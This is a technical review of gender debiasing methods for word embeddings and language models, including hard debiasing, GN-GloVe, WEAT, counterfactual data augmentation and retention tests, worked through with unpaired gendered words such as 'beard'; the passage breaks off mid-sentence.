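Hard debiasing first neutralises every word that is not on the list by subtracting the word's component along the gender direction $g$ and rescaling what remains of the vector to length 1. It then equalises 52 listed pairs, so that the two words in each pair differ only in gender.

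For a masculine word $a$ and a feminine word $b$, equalising works as follows:

$$\mu = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \nu = \mu - (\mu\cdot g)\,g, \qquad a' = \nu + \sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g, \qquad b' = \nu - \sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the two vectors and $\nu$ is that average without its gender component. Both new vectors share $\nu$ and lie at equal distances on either side of it.

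Suppose the first coordinate is gender, with male positive, and the second is childcare. "Grandfather" is at (0.8, 0.6) and "grandmother" at (−0.6, 0.8). "Babysit", already neutralised, is at (0, 1), so its cosine is 0.6 with "grandfather" and 0.8 with "grandmother". The average of the two grandparents is (0.1, 0.7), so $\nu = (0, 0.7)$. Equalising moves them to (0.71, 0.7) and (−0.71, 0.7), which gives "babysit" a cosine of 0.7 with both. Neutralising "babysit" alone left the cosines unequal because part of the stereotype was in the vector for "grandmother".

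"Beard" can't go through this step because the formula needs a second word to average it with and balance it against. An unpaired word on the list keeps its whole vector, including any stereotypes in it. If news stories tend to mention beards in connection with philosophers, "beard" stays close to "philosopher". The method also doesn't test whether the component along $g$ is larger than the facts about facial hair justify.

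An unpaired word that is not on the protected list loses its entire component along $g$. Zhao and colleagues object to this because gender information is essential for some words, plausibly including "breast", in fields such as medicine and social science. This loss would also explain why hard debiasing did no better than chance on the SemBias items with unseen pairs.

### What the crowd workers saw

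Bolukbasi and colleagues generated she–he analogies before and after hard debiasing, took the 150 best pairs each time, and had ten crowd workers judge them. A majority of the workers called 19% of the pairs stereotypes before debiasing and 6% after. The number of pairs they accepted as sensible analogies stayed about the same.

A drop of this size is good evidence that the method works on words like "nurse", but some of the drop is automatic. Two neutralised words have no gender component, so the difference between them can't point along $g$, and the procedure won't return them as a she–he pair. Every remaining pair must therefore include at least one word from the protected list. This holds for all nine pairs that a majority still called stereotypes, including hostess–bartender, ballerina–dancer and maid–housekeeper. "Hostess", "ballerina" and "maid" are on the seed list. The procedure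 also returned diva–superstar, which seven of the ten workers called a stereotype, both before and after debiasing. "Diva" is on the seed list too, so the method didn't change it.

For unpaired words, the results depend on which words the list happened to include:

| Pair (she–he) | When it appeared | Workers who found it sensible | On the seed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ovarian cancer–prostate cancer | before and after | 10 | both |
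| breast–prostate | before | 9 | prostate |
| colon–prostate | after | 6 | prostate |
| mustache–beard | after | 0 | beard |
| uterus–intestine | after | 1 | uterus |
| menopause–puberty | after | 2 | menopause |

Bolukbasi and colleagues cite the analogy between ovarian and prostate cancer as an example of what their method preserves. It did survive, but both phrases are on the protected list, so they were never neutralised. The breast–prostate analogy, which nine workers had accepted, disappeared. Neutralising removed the gender component of "breast", and the procedure then returned "colon" as the female partner of "prostate".

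No worker found the analogy mustache–beard sensible, and none called it a stereotype. Debiasing had removed the masculinity of "mustache" but not of "beard", so in the embedding a mustache became something like a beard for women. The bias count doesn't capture this damage because it includes only pairs that workers recognise as stereotypes.

### GN-GloVe and the gender coordinate

Zhao and colleagues wanted to avoid a separate classifier whose mistakes carry over into the debiasing. Their GN-GloVe learns the vectors from scratch and reserves one coordinate for gender. Each vector has the form $w = [w^{(a)};\, w^{(g)}]$, where $w^{(g)}$ is that single coordinate and $w^{(a)}$ is everything else. Training minimises

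$$J = J_G + 0.8\,J_D + 0.8\,J_E$$

$J_G$ is the ordinary GloVe loss, which makes the vectors reflect how often words occur near each other. $J_D$ pushes masculine and feminine words apart in the gender coordinate. In one of its two versions, the target is 1 for every masculine word and −1 for every feminine one:

$$J_D = \sum_{w \in \Omega_M}\big(1 - w^{(g)}\big)^2 + \sum_{w \in \Omega_F}\big(-1 - w^{(g)}\big)^2$$

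$J_E$ deals with the words on neither gendered list, $\Omega_N$. It penalises any component they have along a gender direction $v_g$ in the other coordinates, which training estimates from paired words:

$$J_E = \sum_{w \in \Omega_N}\big(v_g \cdot w^{(a)}\big)^2$$

Zhao and colleagues use WordNet definitions to sort the whole vocabulary into these three groups, so a word that is neither masculine nor feminine by definition counts as neutral.

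"Beard" is very probably on the masculine list, in which case the target for its gender coordinate is 1, the same as for "father". GN-GloVe has no intermediate target for a mostly male word, although unpaired words often need one.

If "bikini" is on neither list, $J_E$ pushes femininity out of $w^{(a)}$. The word can still have a feminine value in $w^{(g)}$, because neither $J_D$ nor $J_E$ restricts that coordinate for unlisted words. But stereotyped words can also have gendered values there. Zhao and colleagues plotted the gender coordinate and found "doctor" and "housekeeper" leaning in opposite directions. Using the complete vectors therefore keeps the stereotypes about doctors along with the gender of "bikini". Deleting the gender coordinate to remove the stereotypes also deletes the main record of gender in "bikini", "beard" and "mother".

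Deleting the gender coordinate from GN-GloVe reduces bias. Zhao and colleagues used sentences about occupations to test a program that works out which person a pronoun refers to. The gap between its scores on sentences that match a stereotype and sentences that reverse one was 30.2 points with GloVe, 20.5 with GN-GloVe and 16.1 with GN-GloVe without the gender coordinate. On ordinary text, deleting the coordinate lowered the score by only 0.3 points. Neither result shows what happened to unpaired words, because the first test is about occupations and the second is an average over all kinds of text.

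### Direct bias

To measure how much gender remains in an embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined direct bias. The tester chooses a set $N$ of words that should be neutral and averages the size of their cosines with the gender direction:

$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N}|\cos(w, g)|^c$$

The exponent $c$ sets how strict the measure is. With $c = 1$, the usual choice, the score is a plain average. A set of 327 occupations had a direct bias of 0.08 in the Google News embedding. Zhao and colleagues computed a similar average for occupations and found 0.080 for GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe and 0.019 for hard-debiased GloVe.

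The absolute value stops masculine and feminine words from cancelling out. It also means that any gender in a word raises the score, whether or not the gender is correct. Suppose a tester has 100 words with cosines of 0.02 or −0.02. The direct bias is 0.020. The tester now replaces ten of them with unpaired gendered words such as "beard" and "bikini", each with a cosine of 0.30 in the correct direction:

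$$\frac{90 \times 0.02 + 10 \times 0.30}{100} = 0.048$$

The score has more than doubled, although no stereotype was added. Ten stereotyped words like "nurse" at 0.30 would have given the same result. With $c = 2$ the score rises much more, from 0.0004 to about 0.0094.

The bias score can also rank methods in the wrong order. The ideal method here would remove all gender from the 90 neutral words and keep it in the other ten, but it scores 0.030, worse than the 0 from projecting all 100 words. It also scores worse than the original list of 100 neutral words did before any debiasing.

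A tester can avoid this by scoring only occupation words, as the published scores above do. "Beard" then can't inflate the score, but the tester also can't tell from it whether debiasing has damaged "beard". Some occupation words can still inflate the score, because Bolukbasi and colleagues' list includes words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress" and "businessman". If these were among the 327, part of the 0.08 comes from their definitions rather than from bias.

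### WEAT

Direct bias looks at one direction. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017, compares groups of words directly. It needs two target sets $X$ and $Y$, such as science words and arts words, and two attribute sets $A$ and $B$, such as male words and female words. For each target word, the tester computes how much closer it is to $A$ than to $B$:

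$$s(w, A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(w, a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(w, b)$$

The score is the difference between the two target sets. In the version with averages, the tester takes the mean of $s$ over the words in $X$ and subtracts its mean over the words in $Y$.

To judge whether a score could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the target words between $X$ and $Y$ many times and counts how often the shuffled sets give a score at least as high.

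An unpaired word can raise or lower this score. In an invented test of whether an embedding associates science with men and appearance with women, four science words have $s = 0.10$ each, and "face", "hair", "skin" and "smile" have $s = −0.10$ each. "Beard" has $s = 0.30$ and "bikini" has $s = −0.30$.

| Appearance words | Their average | WEAT score |
|---|---|---|
| face, hair, skin, smile | −0.10 | 0.20 |
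| face, hair, skin, beard | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| face, hair, skin, bikini | −0.15 | 0.25 |

The vectors are the same in all three rows. Replacing "smile" with "beard" halves the measured stereotype, and replacing "smile" with "bikini" raises it by a quarter. If a tester removed the gender from the vector for "beard", the score in the second row would go back up, as if debiasing had made the stereotype worse.

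An unpaired word in an attribute set causes a different error. Suppose "face" has a cosine of 0.10 with each of "he", "man", "father" and "son", and with each of their feminine counterparts, so $s$ is zero. If "beard" replaces "son" and has a cosine of 0.50 with "face", the average for the male set rises to 0.20 and $s$ rises to 0.10. "Face" now looks as masculine as the science words did, only because beards grow on faces. Meanings other than gender mostly cancel out between paired words, but the feminine set has no word to offset the facial-hair meaning of "beard".

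The gender lists that *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models* takes from WEAT contain only paired words, such as "uncle" and "aunt", so tests with these lists avoid the second error. Its longer list of 388 attribute words also includes "beards", "womb" and "testosterone". In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) criticise existing lists for other reasons, such as using "nurse" as a female word or including animals such as "cow" and "bull". They want words that clearly label a group of people, which would exclude "beard" too.

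### Do words still cluster by gender?

To measure direct bias or run WEAT, the tester must specify which words should be neutral or which groups to compare. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg instead used the embedding to select the words. They compared the hard-debiased Google News embedding and GN-GloVe with their original versions, after removing the gendered words on the lists published with each method. From the remaining words, they chose the 500 most masculine and the 500 most feminine by their projection on he − she in the original embedding.

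They then sorted these 1,000 words into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that places each vector in the group whose centre is nearest. They gave the algorithm no gender labels. If debiasing had removed all traces of gender, the two groups should match the words' original gender about 50% of the time, as expected by chance.

| Embedding | Match before debiasing | Match after debiasing |
|---|---|---|
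| Google News, hard debiasing | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| GloVe and GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% |

A second experiment used the 5,000 most gendered words. A classifier trained on 1,000 of them predicted the gender of the other 4,000. Its accuracy was 88.9% after hard debiasing, compared with 98.3% before, and 96.5% for GN-GloVe, compared with 98.7% for plain GloVe. WEAT tests with men's and women's first names also still found associations.

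The groups remain because debiasing hardly changes how similar these words are to one another. For the same reason, unpaired words that are off the list can keep some of their gender information. "Bra" loses its component along $g$, but a program could still infer from its neighbours that it has to do with women.

Removing the published lists was supposed to ensure that the 1,000 words were all ones that ought to be neutral, but it didn't quite work for the Google News embedding. Gonen and Goldberg print 20 of the 1,000 words, the five highest and the five lowest for each gender. The feminine ones include "mums", "bra", "breastfeeding" and "burqa". "Mums" is a paired gendered word that the lists missed. The other three are unpaired and gendered by meaning or custom, though Bolukbasi and colleagues would call the two garments neutral. If these words end up in the feminine group, the test counts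 that as bias that debiasing failed to remove.

Gendered words with no counterpart, such as "beard" and "bikini", can't explain most of the result. After hard debiasing, 925 of the 1,000 words were in the group that matched their gender. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 (3 in 20) are unpaired gendered words and all of them are among the 925. Then 775 of the remaining 850 words still match, or 91.2%, barely below the original 92.5%. For the match among the remaining words to fall to 50%, 850 of the 1,000 would have to be legitimately gendered. For GN-GloVe the number is 712. The printed words aren't a random sample, but they include "sassy", "diets", "rookie" and "grinning", which makes such high numbers very unlikely.

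This calculation assumes that the groups would stay the same without the unpaired words, but they might change, because words like "bra" help to determine the centre of the feminine group. K-means may also partly be separating sport from other topics, since the masculine words "rookie", "training camp", "teammates" and "knee surgery" all come from sports reporting. Gonen and Goldberg would probably reply that this is still a problem, because a program that screens job applications could use such topics to favour men. Running the test again without unpaired gendered words would at least show whether the groups depend on them.

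The clustering result is convincing evidence that stereotypes survive debiasing, but 50% is too low a target for a list that contains "bra". A method that keeps "bra" among feminine words and scatters the rest should score somewhat higher.

### Removing more than one direction

If gender is also present outside $g$, one could try removing more directions. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, tested this on embeddings made with GloVe, word2vec (the algorithm behind the Google News embedding) and fastText. They extracted a gender direction from word pairs much as Bolukbasi and colleagues had, along with the directions that account for most of the remaining variation. (Each of these directions is called a principal component.) The first accounts for about 48% of the variation, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for more than 93%. They then measured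 each embedding after removing the first direction, the first two, and so on.

Removing the first direction reduced direct bias almost to zero in all three embeddings. This drop is weak evidence of debiasing, because direct bias measures the projection on a gender direction. If that direction is the first component, removing it makes the score zero by definition. The WEAT score fell more slowly and sometimes rose again, and no single direction had much effect on it. This agrees with Gonen and Goldberg's clustering results.

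Meanwhile the embeddings changed more and more. Kresin and colleagues tracked this with neighbour stability, the share of a word's $k$ nearest neighbours that are still among its $k$ nearest after debiasing:

$$NS(w) = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{\text{before}}(w) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{\text{after}}(w)|}{k}$$

A stability of 1 means that a word's neighbours are all the same, and 0 means that they are all new. Stability generally fell as the researchers removed more directions, which they interpreted as damage to meaning. But a drop in stability for a single word doesn't always mean that its meaning was damaged, as an invented example with five neighbours shows.

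| Word | Neighbours before | Neighbours after | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | doctor, hospital, patient, nanny, housekeeper | doctor, hospital, patient, surgeon, paramedic | 0.6 |
| beard | moustache, stubble, sideburns, man, gentleman | moustache, stubble, sideburns, wig, scarf | 0.6 |

Debiasing has removed two neighbours that "nurse" had because of a stereotype, as intended, but it has also removed the connection between "beard" and men. Each word contributes 0.6 to the average.

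The other measure of damage in the paper, mean vector displacement, has the same problem in a purer form. It is the average distance that debiasing moves a word. When only the first direction $u_1$ is removed, the distance for a word with vector $v$ is

$$\|v - v'\| = \|(v \cdot u_1)\,u_1\| = |v \cdot u_1|$$

If $u_1$ is the gender direction, the right-hand side is also the word's direct bias before debiasing. So the same number measures both the bias removed from a word and the damage done to it. Kresin and colleagues call it bias when they average over a list of neutral words and distortion when they average over the vocabulary. In the toy embedding with "nurse" at (−0.6, 0.8) and "beard" at (0.6, −0.8), both words move by 0.6.

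Averaging displacement separately for stereotyped words and for unpaired gendered words would distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, because a large displacement is a success for the first group and a failure for the second. Kresin and colleagues don't report separate averages, and computing them would require a list of unpaired gendered words, which means deciding whether to include "bikini".

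## Training text balanced by swapping gender

Hard debiasing changes vectors after training, and GN-GloVe changes how training computes them. Researchers can also edit the training text and leave the algorithm unchanged. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, introduced a way to do this called counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). They copy the training text, swap the gendered words in the copy, and train on both versions. For example, if the original text contains "He is a doctor", the copy contains "She is a doctor", so the combined text no longer links doctors more closely to men.

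CDA treats every word outside its list of gendered pairs as neutral, including "beard" and "bikini", so it needs no list of words that should be neutral.

### Making the copy

Lu and colleagues work from a two-way dictionary of pairs such as he–she, king–queen and actor–actress. Their printed list consists of words for people, gods and a few animals. For a dataset $D$ of texts $x$ with correct answers $y$, and a swapping function $c$, the new dataset is

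$$D' = D \cup \{(c(x),\,y) : (x,y)\in D\}$$

The answer $y$ stays the same. If "the doctor" and "he" refer to the same person in the original, "the doctor" and "she" refer to the same person in the copy.

The naive version of $c$ swaps every word in the dictionary. A more careful version adds two grammar rules. It leaves a gendered word unchanged if the word refers to the same person as a proper noun, so "Queen Elizabeth" doesn't become "King Elizabeth". It also uses part-of-speech labels to determine whether "her" becomes "him" or "his".

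To measure bias, Lu and colleagues put occupations into template sentences, compared a program's scores for the "he" and "she" versions, and averaged the size of the difference. They tested a language model and programs that work out who a pronoun refers to.

| Program | Method | Change in occupation bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution | none | – | F1 67.2 |
| Pronoun resolution | CDA with grammar rules | −66% | F1 67.4 |
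| Pronoun resolution | hard debiasing | −32% | F1 67.1 |
| Pronoun resolution | both | −83% | F1 67.1 |
| Language model | none | – | perplexity 83.4 |
| Language model | CDA with grammar rules | −46% | perplexity 84.0 |
| Language model | naive CDA | −85% | perplexity 83.6 |
| Language model | hard debiasing | −72% | perplexity 1,128 |

(Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For F1, higher is better.)

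These results are strong for occupations, since CDA removes much of the bias with almost no loss in performance. As with GN-GloVe, though, neither kind of score would show whether the method had damaged the representation of "beard".

### What swapping does to a word with no counterpart

Let $n(w, \text{he})$ be the number of times a word $w$ occurs near "he" in the original text. If $w$ isn't in the dictionary, it stays where it is in the copy while the pronouns around it change. Every "she" near $w$ becomes "he", so $w$ occurs near "he" in the copy as often as it occurred near "she" in the original. Adding the two texts together gives

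$$n'(w, \text{he}) = n(w, \text{he}) + n(w, \text{she}), \qquad n'(w, \text{she}) = n(w, \text{she}) + n(w, \text{he})$$

The two sums are the same. With invented counts:

| Word | Near "he" before | Near "she" before | Near "he" after | Near "she" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beard | 90 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| nurse | 20 | 80 | 100 | 100 |

GloVe learns from counts of how often words occur together, and after gender swapping these counts no longer distinguish "beard" from "nurse" by gender. Swapping removes the association of "beard" with men along with the stereotype that links "nurse" to women.

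A word in the dictionary, by contrast, stays gendered because it changes along with the pronoun. Suppose "father" occurs 80 times near "he" and 20 times near "she", and "mother" 20 times near "he" and 70 times near "she". In the copy, each "mother" near "she" becomes a "father" near "he", and each "mother" near "he" becomes a "father" near "she". Across the original and the copy, "father" then occurs 80 + 70 = 150 times near "he" and 20 + 20 = 40 times near "she", so it is still clearly male.

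A word keeps its gender under naive CDA only if it has a partner in the dictionary. Hard debiasing has a similar weakness, but researchers can protect "beard" there by adding it to a list, whereas with naive CDA they would also have to find a partner for it.

### Where the counts stay unequal

The grammar rules block some swaps. Suppose they block half of those near each word. Of the 90 cases of "he" near "beard", 45 stay "he" in the copy, and five of the ten cases of "she" become "he". The copy therefore has 50 of each, and the original and copy together have 140 cases of "he" and 60 of "she". For "nurse", the totals are 70 and 130. The rules preserve part of the association for both words, which fits the table above, where naive CDA removes far more occupation bias from the language model than CDA with grammar rules does.

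First names are another exception, because they are not in the dictionary. If "beard" occurs 30 times near "John" and twice near "Mary", naive swapping doubles the counts to 60 and four, so the ratio is still 15 to 1. The same happens with gendered words missing from the dictionary, such as "himself" and "herself".

Links between two words that are not on the swap list also remain. If "beard" appears near "moustache" 40 times in the original text, it does so 80 times in the balanced text, which is twice as long. "Beard" can therefore stay grouped with other words about men's faces even if each of them is equally close to "he" and "she". Stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "receptionist" can stay together for the same reason. *Lipstick on a Pig* found similar grouping after other kinds of debiasing.

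### Substitution and the matching of names

Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, proposed two changes to CDA. CDA duplicates the text, so almost every word count is even and no word occurs exactly once. One of the changes, counterfactual data substitution (CDS), avoids this by making no copy. It swaps all the gendered words in each document with probability one half, and otherwise leaves the document as it is.

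The average result is the same for unpaired words. "Beard" now occurs about 50 times near "he" and 50 times near "she". If its 100 occurrences are all in different documents, the count near "he" has a standard deviation of 5, so "beard" may by chance occur slightly more often near either pronoun.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues' other change is to swap names as well. In a text about a successful executive called Tom, the grammar rules keep "he" in the copy because it refers to Tom. The augmented text then contains the link between "he" and "executive" twice, which could strengthen the stereotype. They built the name pairs for this "names intervention" from US Social Security records of births.

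They represented each name by two numbers: how many babies of its more common gender received it, and how many of the other gender did. They then took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender and looked for the one-to-one matching $\pi$ with the smallest total distance between partners:

$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{2500}\big\|a_i - b_{\pi(i)}\big\|$$

Here $a_i$ is a male name and $b_{\pi(i)}$ its female partner. Both numbers matter because if "James" were swapped with a rare name like "Sybil", nearly all of the contexts for "Sybil" would come from men named James, and swapping "John" with "Taylor", which both boys and girls receive, would often fail to change the gender. A program that recognises names also has to distinguish "Rose" the person from "rose" the flower.

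Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word2vec embeddings on newspaper text (Gigaword) and on Wikipedia. The table gives their results on a WEAT test of whether mathematics is closer to male words and art to female words, and on the SimLex similarity test.

| Method | WEAT effect size, Gigaword | WEAT effect size, Wikipedia | SimLex, Gigaword | SimLex, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.32 | 1.64 | 0.385 | 0.368 |
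| naive CDA | 0.67 | 1.58 | 0.381 | 0.363 |
| CDA with grammar rules | 1.16 | 1.52 | 0.381 | 0.363 |
| CDA with names | −0.49 | 1.06 | 0.380 | 0.365 |
| CDS with names | −0.19 | 1.05 | 0.380 | 0.362 |
| hard debiasing, two directions | −0.73 | 1.05 | 0.395 | 0.375 |

The similarity scores hardly move, which again shows only that the methods do little general damage.

Nearly all the gendered words in the WEAT test are in the dictionary, so naive CDA should bring the score close to zero, but on Wikipedia it barely changes. This may be partly because the effect size divides the WEAT score by the standard deviation of the individual words' scores, so it stays the same if a method shrinks every word's score to a tenth. Names and other unlisted words may also add gender information to the vectors, which would explain why swapping names helps. Whatever the reason, equal counts near "he" and "she"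 don't guarantee a neutral vector, and "beard" may keep more of its masculinity in practice than the derivation suggests.

Swapping names also helped break up the groups of gendered words. Hall Maudslay and colleagues repeated the clustering test from *Lipstick on a Pig*, this time scoring how well the clusters matched the original genders on a scale from 0 to 1. CDS with names scored 0.420 on Gigaword and 0.609 on Wikipedia, 58% and 39% lower than the original embeddings. Some grouping remained, since a classifier could still recover the gender of 88.9% of words on Wikipedia.

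The step that loosens the stereotyped groups also removes one of the remaining links between beards and men. If "John" and "Mary" are partners, the 30 occurrences of "beard" near "John" and two near "Mary" become 32 near each name.

The CDA and CDS embeddings handle paired words comparatively well. On 506 analogies such as boy–girl and nephew–niece, they made fewer errors than the original embeddings. On Gigaword, the best version of hard debiasing got 27.1% of the analogies wrong, compared with 9.3% for the original embedding.

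### Could "beard" have a partner?

Matching works for names because a first name carries little information about a person apart from gender, and most sentences still make sense when "Mary" replaces "John". An algorithm could match "beard" in the same way to a female word that is about as frequent and as strongly gendered, which might well be "bikini".

Suppose "bikini" occurs 15 times near "he" and 85 times near "she". With beard–bikini in the dictionary, "beard" ends up with 90 + 85 = 175 occurrences near "he" and 10 + 15 = 25 near "she", so the pairing preserves its gender association. But the pairing also mixes the two words' other contexts. If "beard" occurs twice near "beach" and "bikini" 60 times, both now occur 62 times near "beach". The swaps also add nonsensical sentences to the training text, such as ones about women trimming their bikinis.

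Hall Maudslay and colleagues write that biological terms such as "breastfeed" and "uterus" are hard to pair. Draelos (2026), in *Matriarchy Classics*, still found partners for many words with no obvious counterpart, to swap the genders in whole novels. The resulting dictionary has over 930 entries, including bearded–haired and petticoat–trousers. Some entries work in only one direction, so "gown" becomes "coat" but "coat" doesn't change.

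Other cases needed editing by hand. In *The Great Gatsby*, a man who has just shaved has a spot of lather on his cheekbone. Draelos moved the lather to a woman's ankle to suggest that she had been shaving her legs, and admits that this is an anachronism for the 1920s. The change works in that sentence, but replacing "cheek" with "ankle" would not work as a general dictionary rule. A human editor can find a counterpart for a beard's role in a particular scene much more easily than for the word itself.

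### Generators that go beyond the dictionary

Dictionaries also make mistakes with words that do have partners. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, found that the method of Hall Maudslay and colleagues changed a "Bachelor of Science" into a "Spinster of Science". They trained a language model, MBCDA, to write the swapped sentences instead. To get examples for training, they

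1. swapped gendered words and names with the existing dictionary
2. used the language model ELECTRA to find words that were improbable in their new context, and blanked them out
3. had another language model, BART, fill the blanks
4. discarded sentences whose gender still looked unchanged to a classifier.

They then trained BART on pairs of original and corrected sentences, with a penalty for output that kept the original gender. The resulting model can swap words that the dictionary lacks. It changed "himself" to "herself", and "Mark" to "Helen" where the dictionary method had left "Mark" unchanged.

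The second step could preserve the gender of "beard" even though the word has no counterpart. Swapping "He trimmed his beard" gives "She trimmed her beard". ELECTRA might mark "beard" as improbable, and BART might replace it with "hair". If this happened in all 90 sentences that link "beard" to "he", the word would end up near "he" 100 times and near "she" 10 times. But ELECTRA might also mark "nurse" in "He is a nurse", since a sentence can be improbable because it is false or because it contradicts a stereotype. Tokpo and Calders report no results for either kind of word.

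In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders (2024) describe their next system, which builds its own dictionary, starting from the single pair she–he. A classifier collects words whose vectors in context resemble those of "she" or "he". A second network separates the gender part of each vector from the rest, replaces it with the average for the other gender, and finds the word that matches the result. The sample of pairs printed in the paper includes soprano–tenor and beautiful–handsome, and also human–female.

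The method finds no counterpart for some of the words that the classifier collects. Tokpo and Calders consider this harmless because they are thinking of neutral words. If the method finds no counterpart for "beard", the word goes through the dictionary stage like any other unlisted word and ends up with equal counts.

Both systems were tested on short biographies from the web. The bias measure is the difference between men and women in how often a classifier correctly identifies one of two groups of occupations.

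| Measure | System tested | Original text | Dictionary with names | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | MBCDA | 56.6 | 59.8 | 59.7 |
| Perplexity | FairFlow | 41.0 | 43.5 | 39.9 |
| Gender changed (%) | MBCDA | 0.0 | 98.7 | 99.0 |
| Gender changed (%) | FairFlow | 0.04 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Bias | MBCDA | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.043 |
| Bias | FairFlow | 0.133 | 0.055 | 0.057 |

The generators produce somewhat more natural text, but on these biographies they reduce bias about as much as the dictionary does. None of the measures shows whether a sentence is still true. In one biography, MBCDA changed "her Bachelor of Nursing" into "his Master of Nursing". That sentence is fluent and has the intended gender, so it scores well on the first two measures despite the invented degree.

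### Checking whether swapped sentences are plausible

Swapping gendered words can produce nonsense. The review *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives the example of "she gave birth" becoming "he gave birth". How often such errors occur depends on the text and on what counts as an error. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports that only 22 of the 500 swapped sentences checked were incorrect, mostly because a name no longer matched its pronoun.

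Görge and colleagues got a much worse result for ordinary swapping in 2025. One person judged 100 sentences for grammar, truth and context, and found that ordinary swapping had made the right decision in 40% of them, compared with 77% for the team's improved method. The improved method skips sentences with years or with political or historical terms, uses a language model to choose most of the replacements, and then uses a language model to check whether the new sentence is grammatical and factually correct. The instructions give "The man is pregnant" as an example to reject.

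This kind of check comes closest to handling unpaired words, because it can reject a swap based on the sentence's meaning. Pregnancy is an easy case, though. "She trimmed her beard" is unusual but possible, and the instructions don't specify whether to reject it. A model that rejects anything unusual would also reject some sentences about male nurses.

The basic method in this comparison can also make a word's gender imbalance worse. It replaces words of the more frequent gender, here male words, in half of the sentences and makes no swaps in the other direction. On the invented counts, "beard" would go from 90 male and 10 female to an average of 45 and 55, but "nurse" would go from 20 and 80 to 10 and 90, even though the text as a whole would have more even numbers of male and female words.

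In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) use a language model to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. They then discard the 30% of sentences with the highest semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the meanings of several generated versions differ. The language model BERT originally preferred a meaningful continuation to a meaningless one in 79.9% of cases. This fell to 68.4% with ordinary counterfactual data augmentation, but only to 78.7% with the new method. However, semantic entropy measures uncertainty, so the filter can keep a false sentence if its meaning is clear. Parihar and colleagues mention fact-checking only as future work.

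People can also make the decision themselves. For *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test of pronoun resolution, annotators discarded swapped passages that contradicted common knowledge. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of how language models judge the urgency of emergency patients, excludes 22 cases from its gender-swapped pairs because they involve pregnancy or testicular, ovarian, prostate or cervical complaints. This short list of unpaired gendered topics works because the researchers knew their cases well, but nobody could go through the training text of a large language model this way.

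### How much the loss matters

A good defence of CDA is that few programs need to associate beards with men. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019) motivates the method with a program that filters résumés and favours male engineers. Such a program has no legitimate use for an applicant's gender, and few résumés mention a beard. If CDA removes the preference for men but also makes "beard" gender-neutral, an employer should accept that loss of information.

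Losing the association between beards and men matters slightly more in translation. Spanish has different words for a male and a female doctor, so a program that translates "The doctor stroked a grey beard" has to choose between them, and the beard is the only clue. Usually the text also has a pronoun. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) and *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) both swap gendered words in English sentences and produce matching translations, so that the translated noun follows the pronoun rather than the stereotype. Translating "doctor" as male when the pronoun is "she" is surely a more common error than choosing the wrong gender for someone with a beard, and a more harmful one.

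The defence depends on the stereotypes going away. Görge and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on their balanced text and found no consistent improvement on bias tests. Some of the gains also appeared after fine-tuning on the unbalanced text, so those can't be attributed to swapping.

It also assumes that the two effects must occur together, which may not be true. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that swapping pronouns only in documents that mention stereotyped professions reduced gender bias in language models of two sizes. If a tenth of the occurrences of "beard" near each pronoun were in such documents, swapping there would change its counts only from 90 and 10 to 82 and 18. This approach needs a list of stereotyped professions, which is far easier to write than a list of partners for words like "beard".

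The defence is weakest in medicine. A program that processes patient records needs to associate prostate cancer with male patients, and "prostate", like "beard", has no counterpart in the dictionary.

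## Tests that score retained gender information

A program for patient records needs some gender information, but the tests in the previous sections can't show whether a debiasing method has kept it. Similarity tests are hardly affected by gender information, while direct bias and WEAT count any of it as bias. Dev, Li and colleagues (2020) created two retention tests in *OSCAR*, which score how much legitimate gender information survives debiasing. They also proposed a debiasing method, OSCaR (Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification), that should do well on these tests.

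They argue that projection is too aggressive because it weakens stereotyped links but also changes how "pregnant" relates to "female" and "mother". They illustrate the damage with natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a program classifies whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither (labeled "neutral").

"A matriarch sold a watch" entails "A woman sold a watch", because a matriarch is a woman by definition. An NLI program with ordinary GloVe vectors gave entailment a probability of 97%. After projection, the probability of entailment fell to 16%, while neutral rose to 62% and contradiction made up the remaining 22%.

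### WEAT*

The first retention test, WEAT*, uses the WEAT formula with different words. The target set $X$ contains seven common male words, such as "man", "brother" and "his", and $Y$ contains seven female ones, such as "woman", "sister" and "hers".

In an ordinary WEAT test, the attribute sets $A$ and $B$ might be stereotyped occupations, and a score near zero is good. In WEAT*, $A$ and $B$ are words that ought to be male and female, such as "gentleman" and "matriarch", so a higher score is better. With $s(w, A, B)$ again standing for how much closer $w$ is to $A$ than to $B$,

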